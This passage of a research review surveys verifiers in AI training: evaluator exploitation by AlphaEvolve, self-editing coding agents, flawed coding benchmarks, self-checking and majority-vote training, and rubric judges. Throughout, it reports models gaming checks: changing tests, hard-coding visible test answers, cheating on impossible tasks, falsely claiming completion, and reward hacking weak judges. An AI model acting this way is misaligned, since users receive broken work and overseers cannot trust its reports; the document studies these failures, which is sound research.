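Georgiev and colleagues found that the design of the evaluator strongly affected the results. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. An evaluator could count the touching pairs, but then cylinders that almost touch would score no higher than cylinders that are far apart. A score based on the distances between cylinders led to faster and better results because small improvements raised it.

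AlphaEvolve also exploited mistakes in the evaluators. Suppose a problem requires a curve that never goes below zero, and the evaluator checks it at a thousand points. The search may find a curve that scores well only because it dips below zero between those points. The leap-year tests have the same kind of gap. An ordinary programmer might pass them with an incorrect program by accident, but a search that tries thousands of programs is likely to find any gap that raises the score.

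Expert advice also made a large difference. In a problem about sets of points called Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve at first found only mediocre constructions. The researchers then told it that a certain better size was possible, but not how to achieve it. It immediately found better constructions and eventually reached that size. Nobody could have confidently given it that hint for a truly open problem.

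Setting up a mathematical problem usually took no more than a few hours, but other problems can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led to valid solutions. They often noticed what was missing from their specification only after seeing early results. In such cases, people do much of the difficult work between runs by changing the evaluator.

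### Agents that edit their own code

A coding agent is a language model together with the code that gives it instructions and tools. That code is itself a program, so a search loop can try to improve it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can prove this for realistic agents, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a score on coding benchmarks.

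Their system starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each round, it chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents that score well and have few offspring are more likely to be chosen, but any agent can be. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, while the language model stays the same. The resulting agent tries ten tasks first, then more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

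After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. The best agent could view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a task and choose among them. One run took about two weeks.

The reported gain on Polyglot, a benchmark that uses several programming languages, depends on which tasks are counted. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the success rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points. Some difference is normal, because a search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one.

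Much of the improvement was still real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to evolve it. The agent that evolved on Polyglot showed weaker transfer to SWE-bench, where the score rose from 20.0% to 24.5%. When Zhang and colleagues had a fixed agent make all the edits, progress soon levelled off. The system also did worse without the archive, when each new agent had to build on the latest one. On SWE-bench, the winning agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their own parents, and a search that kept only the best agent would have discarded them.

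In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built more protection into the scoring. In their system, AIDE², an agent works on research tasks and sees a public score, but the loop keeps a rewrite of the agent only if the rewrite does better on hidden data. Over eight days, the loop tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. On four benchmarks not used in the selection, the final agent matched or beat one that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

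They also measured reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving the goal it stands for. On a separate set of tasks, the share of attempts involving reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. Reducing it was not a goal of the loop. Selecting on hidden scores is a plausible explanation, since a trick that raises only the public score does not help an agent get selected.

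Neither result shows that such a loop keeps getting faster. Srikanth and colleagues had one of the evolved agents make the rewrites, and it found further improvements. But the results were too noisy, and repeating the run too expensive, to tell whether it did this better than the engineers' agent. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with a fixed editor is stronger evidence that improved agents make better edits, but it depends on their assumption that success on coding benchmarks reflects skill at self-modification.

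Most later work has tried to choose the next edit better. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by the success of all its descendants. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) compared the Huxley-Gödel Machine with a method that predicts how useful an edit will be before running it. Every method could use the same number of test runs, and the final scores came from tasks not used in the search.

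With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the starting agent solved 57.4% of these new tasks on Polyglot. The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised this to 64.0% and the predictive method to 65.2%, averaged over twelve runs. On an easier benchmark, HumanEval+, the starting agent solved 82.3% and both methods reached about 86.5%. A single round of trial and selection achieved about two-thirds of that gain. It took the best of 96 early edits, none more than two steps from the starting agent, and reached 85.1%.

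### Rebuilding video games

Companies normally release video games only as machine code, which computers can run but people find very hard to read. Hobbyists have long tried to reconstruct the source code, the readable version that programmers write, and an AI agent can try this too.

A hobbyist reconstructing a game's source code can check a function by compiling it into machine code and comparing the result with the original game byte by byte. The comparison requires no human judgment, so a search loop can try many versions of a function and keep one that matches. Each function can be checked separately, so an agent gets useful feedback long before it has finished the whole game.

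If the bytes match, the rebuilt function does exactly what the original did, including any bugs. The check requires no test inputs or description of how the game should behave. But it doesn't show whether the source code is readable. A compiler may turn `x * 2` and `x + x` into the same instruction, and the machine code usually lacks the names and comments from the original source. Source code that matches perfectly can therefore be almost as hard to understand as the machine code.

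Few software projects have such a complete standard. Someone who wants a new feature has no finished program to copy, so they must rely on tests that cover only part of what they want.

### What maintainers think of passing patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of software maintainers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches from the benchmark, 265 of which had passed its tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

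The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted in the past, and approved only 68% of them. Maintainers' judgments are noisy too, so METR treated 68% as the highest approval rate anyone could expect and divided each model's rate by it. A model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the benchmark's scores were still about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' on average. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

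The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had accepted programs that didn't work. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Those count as false positives only if the goal includes code that other people can maintain, which it does for a maintainer but perhaps not for someone writing a program to use once.

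The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid patch. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found this mistake in only one. This is a small sample, and METR's selection covered only three of the benchmark's twelve projects.

The models had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise, so the study does not show that the models were unable to write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR's finding is mainly a reason not to assume that a model with a benchmark score of 60% can handle 60% of real issues.

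### Faulty and incomplete tests

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because of faulty tasks and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, in its place. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks under human supervision and judged 200 broken. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken.

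Some tests required details the instructions never mentioned, which leads to false negatives. Others covered too little of the requested feature, which leads to false positives. The engineers reported low coverage more often than any other fault, in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents reported it in only 4.1%. The audit closely reviewed only the flagged tasks, so it may have missed other faults.

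The best score on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The score alone doesn't show whether the model submitted incomplete fixes that passed weak tests, guessed requirements missing from the instructions, or had seen the original fixes during training.

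A natural remedy is to write more tests. Stroebl and colleagues did this for short functions, and their longer test suites exposed wrong programs that had passed shorter ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies the same remedy to 30 much larger tasks, from a small data-format reader to an entire operating-system kernel. The agent can see tests that check one feature at a time. For a database, these might separately cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. A hidden set of tests combines the features, as a real user would. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and a complete reference program passes both sets.

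Nearly every agent scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but often much lower on the hidden ones. The gap was 43 to 48 percentage points for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Large gaps were more common on large projects. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explains only part of this, since some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide easily into separate parts. Giving the agents more search steps did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

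Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. A few agents did write programs that stored the answers to the visible tests. But an agent can also build each feature without cheating and then fail to make the features work together, which is harder. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation and deliberate exploitation equally well. Either way, the user gets a program that passes every visible test and then fails in normal use.

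### Tests that no honest program can pass

To measure deliberate exploitation, researchers need tasks that cannot be passed honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the instructions. In one version, a test requires a wrong answer. In another, two tests require different answers to the same question. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, and to stop and report any faulty test. A model that passes must have broken these rules, so the researchers don't have to judge its intentions from its code.

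GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks on the version of SWE-bench with one wrong answer, and 54% on the version with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of short programming-contest problems with one wrong answer, so a single "cheating rate" for a model would mean little. Some models mostly changed the tests, while others more often wrote code that handled the tests as special cases.

GPT-5's rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On contest problems with contradictory tests, it was 92% under a looser prompt and 1% under a prompt that said to stop if the tests were faulty. An instruction to "pass all tests" may reasonably suggest that the user cares most about the tests, so part of the 92% probably reflects unclear instructions. Unclear instructions can't explain the 54% on SWE-bench, where the prompt was already strict.

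Zhong and colleagues also found that letting models see their failures and submit again raised the average success rate on genuine tasks from 80% to 83%, but raised cheating on contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the models then solved fewer genuine tasks. Letting models hand an impossible task to a person reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

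More recent models still do this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default. It also cites tests in which GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's cheating rate as 37.5%, or 20.0% with a prompt that discourages cheating. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

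These results come from different tasks and prompts, so they can't be compared with the 2025 figures to show a trend. They also don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work, where most tasks are possible. But developers don't always know which of their tests are faulty. If a third of the tasks in a widely used benchmark can be broken, some tasks in a large training set probably are too, and training on them would reward models for finding a way to pass.

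### Laboratory tests

In much of science, the verifier is a physical measurement. For example, a computer can propose designs for a new protein that binds, or sticks, to a chosen target molecule, but only a laboratory test can confirm that a design works.

Even a low success rate can be useful here. If each design had an 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 would have a 90% chance of containing at least one that binds, according to the coverage formula. The chance would be lower if similar designs tended to fail together.

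Testing a protein design in the laboratory is much slower than running a test suite. Researchers have to order DNA for each design, grow cells that produce the protein, purify it and measure whether it sticks to the target, which often takes weeks. AlphaEvolve can learn from thousands of scored programs in one run, but at two weeks per round, a thousand rounds of laboratory tests would take 38 years. Scientists therefore test many designs in each batch and use computer predictions to choose which ones to include. These predictions are fast but can be wrong, so a good design that scores badly on them may never be tested.

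Binding is itself only a proxy if the goal is a medicine. A protein can bind to its target without changing what the target does, or it can also bind to other molecules in the body. Further laboratory experiments can find some of these problems fairly soon, but showing that a treatment is safe and effective in people takes clinical trials, which usually last years.

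## Experiments on models checking their own answers

Proof assistants, test suites and laboratory measurements give a search loop information that the model did not already have. When no such check exists, the easiest substitute is to ask the model whether its answer is right. This can help only if the model is better at recognising right answers than at producing them, and several research groups have measured how often that is true.

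### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the generation-verification gap an exact definition. A model answers a question many times, scores its own answers and discards those with low scores. Then

gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

If 40% of a model's answers are right, and 55% of the answers it keeps after checking are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. If a model accepts right and wrong answers equally often, filtering doesn't change the share that are right, and the gap is zero, however confident the model sounds. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the percentage of answers the model gets wrong. In the first example, the relative gap is 15 divided by 60, or 25%.

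Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from open models of the time. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, even though they solved some of the problems. When the models explained their verdicts and gave scores out of ten, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computing used to train the model. When they had some models check other models' answers, the gap was larger with a stronger verifier and smaller with a stronger generator.

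The benefit of filtering also depended on the task. The largest model in one family answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers raised this by less than one percentage point. A model that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to about 26%, but the smaller models gained nothing. They could not reliably check even a finished four-by-four grid. So a particular model may gain nothing from filtering its own answers, even on a problem that is easy to check in the sense of complexity theory.

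Song and colleagues then trained models on the answers they had kept and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for large and small models. Single attempts became more accurate, but the chance of at least one right answer among many attempts fell. Two models gained more in the first round than filtering could explain, and the extra gain came from learning to write final answers in the required format rather than from better reasoning.

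### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model can make better use of knowledge it already has by training on its own outputs, even though information theory holds that processing data cannot create new information. The paper defines sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the answers it scores most highly itself. The simplest score is the probability that the model assigns to the complete answer.

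Suppose a model answers in two steps, starting with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, it continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each complete answer starting with A has a probability of 20%. After B, it always continues the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. A system that picks the most likely option at each step will start with A and miss the most likely complete answer. With longer answers, finding the most likely one can be NP-hard, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy.

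In one set of experiments, models wrote 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable. On many tasks, this did better than choosing the most likely next word at each step. Fine-tuning a model on its selected answers also improved its later answers, without it having to write 50 each time.

Sharpening helps only if the answers a model rates highest tend to be right. If its top-rated answer is a common misconception, sharpening will make the misconception more frequent. Sharpening also can't select an answer that the model never generates.

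### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that researchers use "generation-verification gap" for at least three different things. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. A computational gap exists when solving a problem takes more work than checking the solution, as in sudoku. An aesthetic gap is the ability to recognise good writing or art without being able to produce it. Researchers can measure the first two against correct answers, but aesthetic judgments have no such standard, which makes the aesthetic gap the hardest to study and the most relevant to tasks with weak specifications.

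Davidson and colleagues studied factual gaps by inventing facts, so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. One fact was that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote 25 such facts in each of six subjects and expressed each fact in ten differently worded sentences. They then fine-tuned models from four open families, at two sizes each, on these sentences. The models had to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in training.

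In every family, the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could reliably confirm the cure but almost never name it. The gap usually closed with more training, though in one small model it persisted throughout. The usual measure of training progress, how well the model predicts its training text, did not indicate when the gap opened or closed.

The researchers next trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy. The researchers then replaced some facts with new versions, as if doctors had adopted a different cure. The models switched to naming the new cure, but when asked about each cure separately, they confirmed both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences didn't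 indicate that the old cure was wrong, and real news often leaves this out too.

Larger commercial models showed similar patterns on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model can check each claim separately. Assuming the two verdicts are independent, it will accept only the correct score about 70% of the time, only the incorrect score about 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. Giving the models more time to reason did not close the gap between answering and checking.

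This is compatible with the trivia result, where checking added almost nothing, because the wrong answers came from different places. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the wrong answers themselves, whereas a model filtering its own answers has to reject mistakes that were plausible enough for it to generate. Guessing also helps more with checking than with answering, since a model with no relevant knowledge can guess right half the time on a yes-or-no question but will almost never guess an invented name. A model can therefore be useful for checking other people's claims even if it is poor at checking its own.

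### Training a model to check itself

Practice at solving problems might be expected to make a model better at checking solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested this on three models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained one copy of each to solve mathematics problems and another only to decide whether its own solutions were right. They then asked all the copies to judge solutions written by a different model:

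| Share of solutions judged correctly | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not improve checking. The results for the two smaller models fit that conclusion, but the largest model became almost as good at checking by learning to solve problems as by learning to check answers.

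Training models to check answers and then testing them on solving problems worked better. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the copies trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve. The copies trained to check scored 21.7% against 20.2% for the smallest model, 29.5% against 28.5% for the middle one, and 38.4% against 38.9% for the largest. The largest model wrote about a quarter as much text per problem when trained to check as when trained to solve. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised average scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points over training only to solve.

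One likely reason is that judging a solution properly requires working through much of the problem, so the model practises the reasoning needed to solve it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model also learns to notice when its own reasoning is going wrong. But these models learned from an automatic check of every verdict against an answer key, not from their own judgment alone. The study is good evidence that checking is a useful skill to train, but it doesn't show that a model can learn to check without an answer key.

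### Closed loops on logic puzzles

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) removed the answer key in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They used "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who from their statements. Each puzzle has one solution, out of four possible answers for two people and 256 for eight.

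The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and checked each one 16 times. If at least 60% of the checks approved a solution, it counted as right, and if at least 60% rejected it, it counted as wrong. The researchers discarded the rest and trained the model to prefer the solutions it had approved. In a second version, the model criticised and revised its solutions, then learned from cases where it judged that a revision had fixed a mistake. For comparison, the researchers trained copies of the model with the true solutions as labels. All the training puzzles in this comparison had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

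| Share of test puzzles solved | Before training | Own verdicts | Own revisions | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

The smallest model gained almost nothing, and even the 8.4% was the best result from four approval thresholds. The other three thresholds, including the standard 60%, made the model worse. Someone without the true solutions would not have known which threshold to choose.

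Before training, the smallest model approved 16 out of 50 right solutions and 15 out of 50 wrong ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information. The 4-billion-parameter model did only slightly better, approving 26 right solutions and 21 wrong ones. After one round of training on its own verdicts, it approved 31 right and 9 wrong.

Qi and colleagues describe a size threshold, but they also suggest that a model needs to solve about 30% of the puzzles before its verdicts become useful. The Qwen model's results support the second explanation, because it is larger than the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model but started with a lower score and gained much less. Four models are too few to locate a threshold precisely.

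On harder puzzles, with six to eight people, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 10% to 18% after one round of training on its own verdicts and was at about 20% after three. It had trained only on easy puzzles, which was part of the problem, since training on true labels for the same puzzles brought it to only 21%. But a round on its own verdicts followed by a round on true labels raised the score to 30%, which self-checking alone never reached. The 12-billion-parameter model did as well on the hard puzzles when trained on its own revisions as when trained on true labels, though it still failed almost three-quarters of them.

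Most of the improvement looks like sharpening, meaning that the loop made the model more likely to give answers it could already find. After three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 44% of the puzzles with one attempt, up from 31%. But the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

The gains were smaller when Qi and colleagues trained on a broad collection of reasoning questions, including some with no simple answer to check. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by 1.6 points on one mathematics benchmark and 2.9 on another. They suspect that the model couldn't distinguish sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones. The training questions also differed more from the tests, which could also explain the smaller gains.

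### Correcting an answer without outside feedback

A model can also try to correct its answer without further training. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) notes that performance fell on every benchmark in that study. It distinguishes self-correction without outside feedback from correction with "oracle" feedback, which comes from a reliable outside source. Oracle feedback lets a model change only its wrong answers. Without it, the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

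Whether self-correction helps therefore depends on how many answers it repairs and how many it spoils. Qi and colleagues counted both for the 4-billion model on 100 puzzles. One round of revision repaired 27 wrong answers and spoiled 12 right ones, raising the number of right answers from 59 to 74. For the 1-billion model, the two numbers were nearly equal, especially on harder puzzles. So the 2023 finding still holds for the weakest models, but no longer for every model and task.

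Reasoning models often pause to "verify" a step, but Chen and colleagues cite analyses from 2024 and 2025 which found that most of these pauses have little effect on the final answer. In their own test, they inserted mistakes into partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems and had models continue them. Models trained to solve problems recovered only slightly more often than untrained ones, while models trained to check recovered much more often.

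These models are small by the standards of late 2026. The strongest systems now write long, correct proofs in ordinary prose, which would be hard without catching many of their own mistakes. But most published experiments that separate self-checking from outside help use models small enough for researchers to retrain.

### Rewarding agreement

A system can generate several answers to the same question and treat the most common one as correct, instead of asking a model for a verdict. Reinforcement learning then rewards every attempt that gave this answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an early result from TTRL, a system that used this method on MATH-500. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts rose from 66.4% to 85.2% without any answer key.

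He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what such a reward does to a single question. If the majority answer has probability p, fully optimising for one round's reward changes it to

new p = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how far training may move the model. Real updates go only part of the way. Suppose k = 2 and the right answer starts with a probability of 60%. It rises to 75% after one round and 86% after two. Now suppose that a wrong answer starts at 50% and the right one at 30%. After three rounds the wrong answer is at 89% and the right one has fallen to 7%. As long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability keeps moving towards 100%, whether it is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

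*SIMIT* (2026) finds that a wrong majority answer does limited damage if training always compares the model with its original version. The right answer's probability still falls below its starting value, but extra updates do not keep lowering it.

He and colleagues found that majority-vote training at first matched or beat training on true labels. Later, the model's answers became more consistent while its accuracy fell. They tried many settings, and even the most stable failed after about 1,000 training steps. In a related experiment, they rewarded a model for confidence and trained it separately on each of 25 problems. On 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in its original answer, right or wrong. On the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

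*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model trained on science questions learned to give 0 as its final answer every time. For one question, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but still answered 0. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

The formula for a single question doesn't explain why training helps with questions where the majority answer is wrong. Wilson and colleagues found that it helps because each training step combines the updates from many questions into one change to the model. With batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

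Errors cancel in this way only if they don't share a pattern. Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing about 20% of the true labels. When they chose the labels at random, the update still pointed in almost exactly the right direction. When they chose them by the length of the solution, the update's similarity to the right direction fell from about 1 to 0.29, where 0 means unrelated. With 31% reversed in this way, the update pointed slightly away from the right direction. Errors in the votes behaved like the random reversals on all five models examined, because the models' mistakes were mostly specific to each question.

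True labels still led to a better model. After 20 steps, single-attempt accuracy had risen by 24 points with votes and 26 with true labels, but the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts had risen by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 with true labels. With votes, the model mainly learned to give its majority answer more often, while training on true labels also corrected many more of the majority answers. These runs used one Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness, so the results may overstate the benefit of voting.

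Training can succeed early and still collapse later. At first, a model's mistakes differ from question to question and mostly cancel. But a habit such as always answering 0 is the same on every question, and voting does not correct it once it starts to earn rewards. Wilson and colleagues followed the errors for only nine steps but already found them accumulating slightly faster than independent errors would.

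Several methods try to prevent the collapse by making it harder for a model to reach agreement just by repeating its usual answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewords each question and uses the votes on both versions, which kept voting accuracy stable in runs where it fell sharply under ordinary voting. In *Co-RL* (2026), each of two models learns from the other's majority answer, so a model whose most common answer is wrong can still move towards the right one if the other model has it. Using more models does not always prevent collapse. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the verdicts of the model being trained and three others, and training became smoother but still collapsed late in the run.

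### When a model's own judgment adds information

Asking a model to check an answer is most useful when checking draws on something that writing the answer did not. A model that filled a sudoku grid by guessing can then check the rows and columns. A model that has half-learned a fact may recognise a name it can't recall. Song and colleagues found that even different ways of asking the same model to check an answer give partly different information. For one large model, three checking methods each had a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, while keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

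Checking adds little when the mistake comes from a missing fact or a false belief, because the model still lacks the fact or holds the belief when it checks the answer. A second model may make the same mistake. Davidson and colleagues found that two leading model families, each over 90% accurate on past stock-market prices, failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance.

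A developer can test whether a model's verdicts are useful by taking 100 of its answers, finding out which are right, and comparing how often the model approves the right and wrong ones. If the rates are nearly equal, as they were for the 1-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, the verdicts are of little use. Song and colleagues note that even a verifier that tends to prefer wrong answers can be made useful if a small labelled set reveals this tendency, because a developer can then reverse its scores.

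On a task with a weak specification, those labels may not exist. Voting is often impossible too, since two essays rarely share a final answer. A model might still recognise a good research plan more reliably than it can write one, but nobody can measure that gap without another way to tell which plans are good.

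## Experiments on training against rubrics and learned judges

Even when nobody can check an answer exactly, people can often list some of what a good answer should contain. Teachers, for example, mark essays against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. If a language model can judge whether an answer meets each criterion, a search loop can also use a rubric to score open-ended answers.

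### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on medical and science questions. Each question has its own rubric. A learned judge decides yes or no for each criterion, and then

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

If the rubric's only criterion is that the final answer matches the key, the reward is 1 or 0 and the method is ordinary RLVR. With more criteria, the reward can take values in between, but training otherwise works the same way.

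One question in the medical data is about a 65-kilogram man whose blood has become dangerously acidic, with a "base deficit" of 40. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. These are four of the rubric's seven criteria, slightly shortened:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Uses the formula base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents (mEq) over the first four hours | 5 |
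| Explains that doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, because overcorrecting is dangerous | 4 |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose chosen for safety | 3 |

Suppose a model answers, "40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780, so give 780 mEq." This meets the criterion about the formula but fails the ones about the dose and the explanation. It also fails the last criterion, because it shows the calculation without mentioning a lower dose. Its reward on these four criteria is 5/17, or 0.29. An answer that says only "give about 150 mEq over four hours" meets a different criterion with the same weight, so it also gets 0.29. Because the reward adds up the weights of the criteria met, a correct formula can make up for a dangerous recommendation, in this case five times the recommended dose.

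Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score out of ten. This gave the best results overall, though a single score makes it harder to see why an answer did well.

### Evidence that rubrics help

The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In one comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 of these conversations. The model scored 23.9% when trained with a judge that rated answers out of ten without other guidance. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written by a model without a reference answer raised it to 32.0%. A rubric based on a reference answer did best, at 35.9%, slightly ahead of the physicians' rubrics at 34.8%. So the rubric format helps, but part of the benefit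 comes from expert knowledge that someone has to supply.

HealthBench is a favourable test for this method because it also grades answers against rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, doesn't have this weakness. On that test, the rubric-trained model beat the one trained on plain scores by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

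In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a small model to write short fiction, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Before training, the researchers had the model write several stories, compare them in pairs and pick the best. GPT-5.2 usually rated the chosen story above a single attempt, and did so more often when there were more stories to choose from. This is some evidence of a generation-verification gap in fiction, although the standard was another model's judgment.

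Rubrics can also supplement exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a system that used exact checks on problems with definite answers and rubrics on open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either reward alone.

### Training under a weak judge and a strong one

A judge's price matters because it has to grade every attempt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) studied what a model learns from a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, over a long training run. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in four separate runs, two on about 12,500 medical questions and two on about 19,800 science questions. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and more expensive.

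Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) formed a reference panel that applied the same rubrics to the same answers but had no influence on training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

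| Share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

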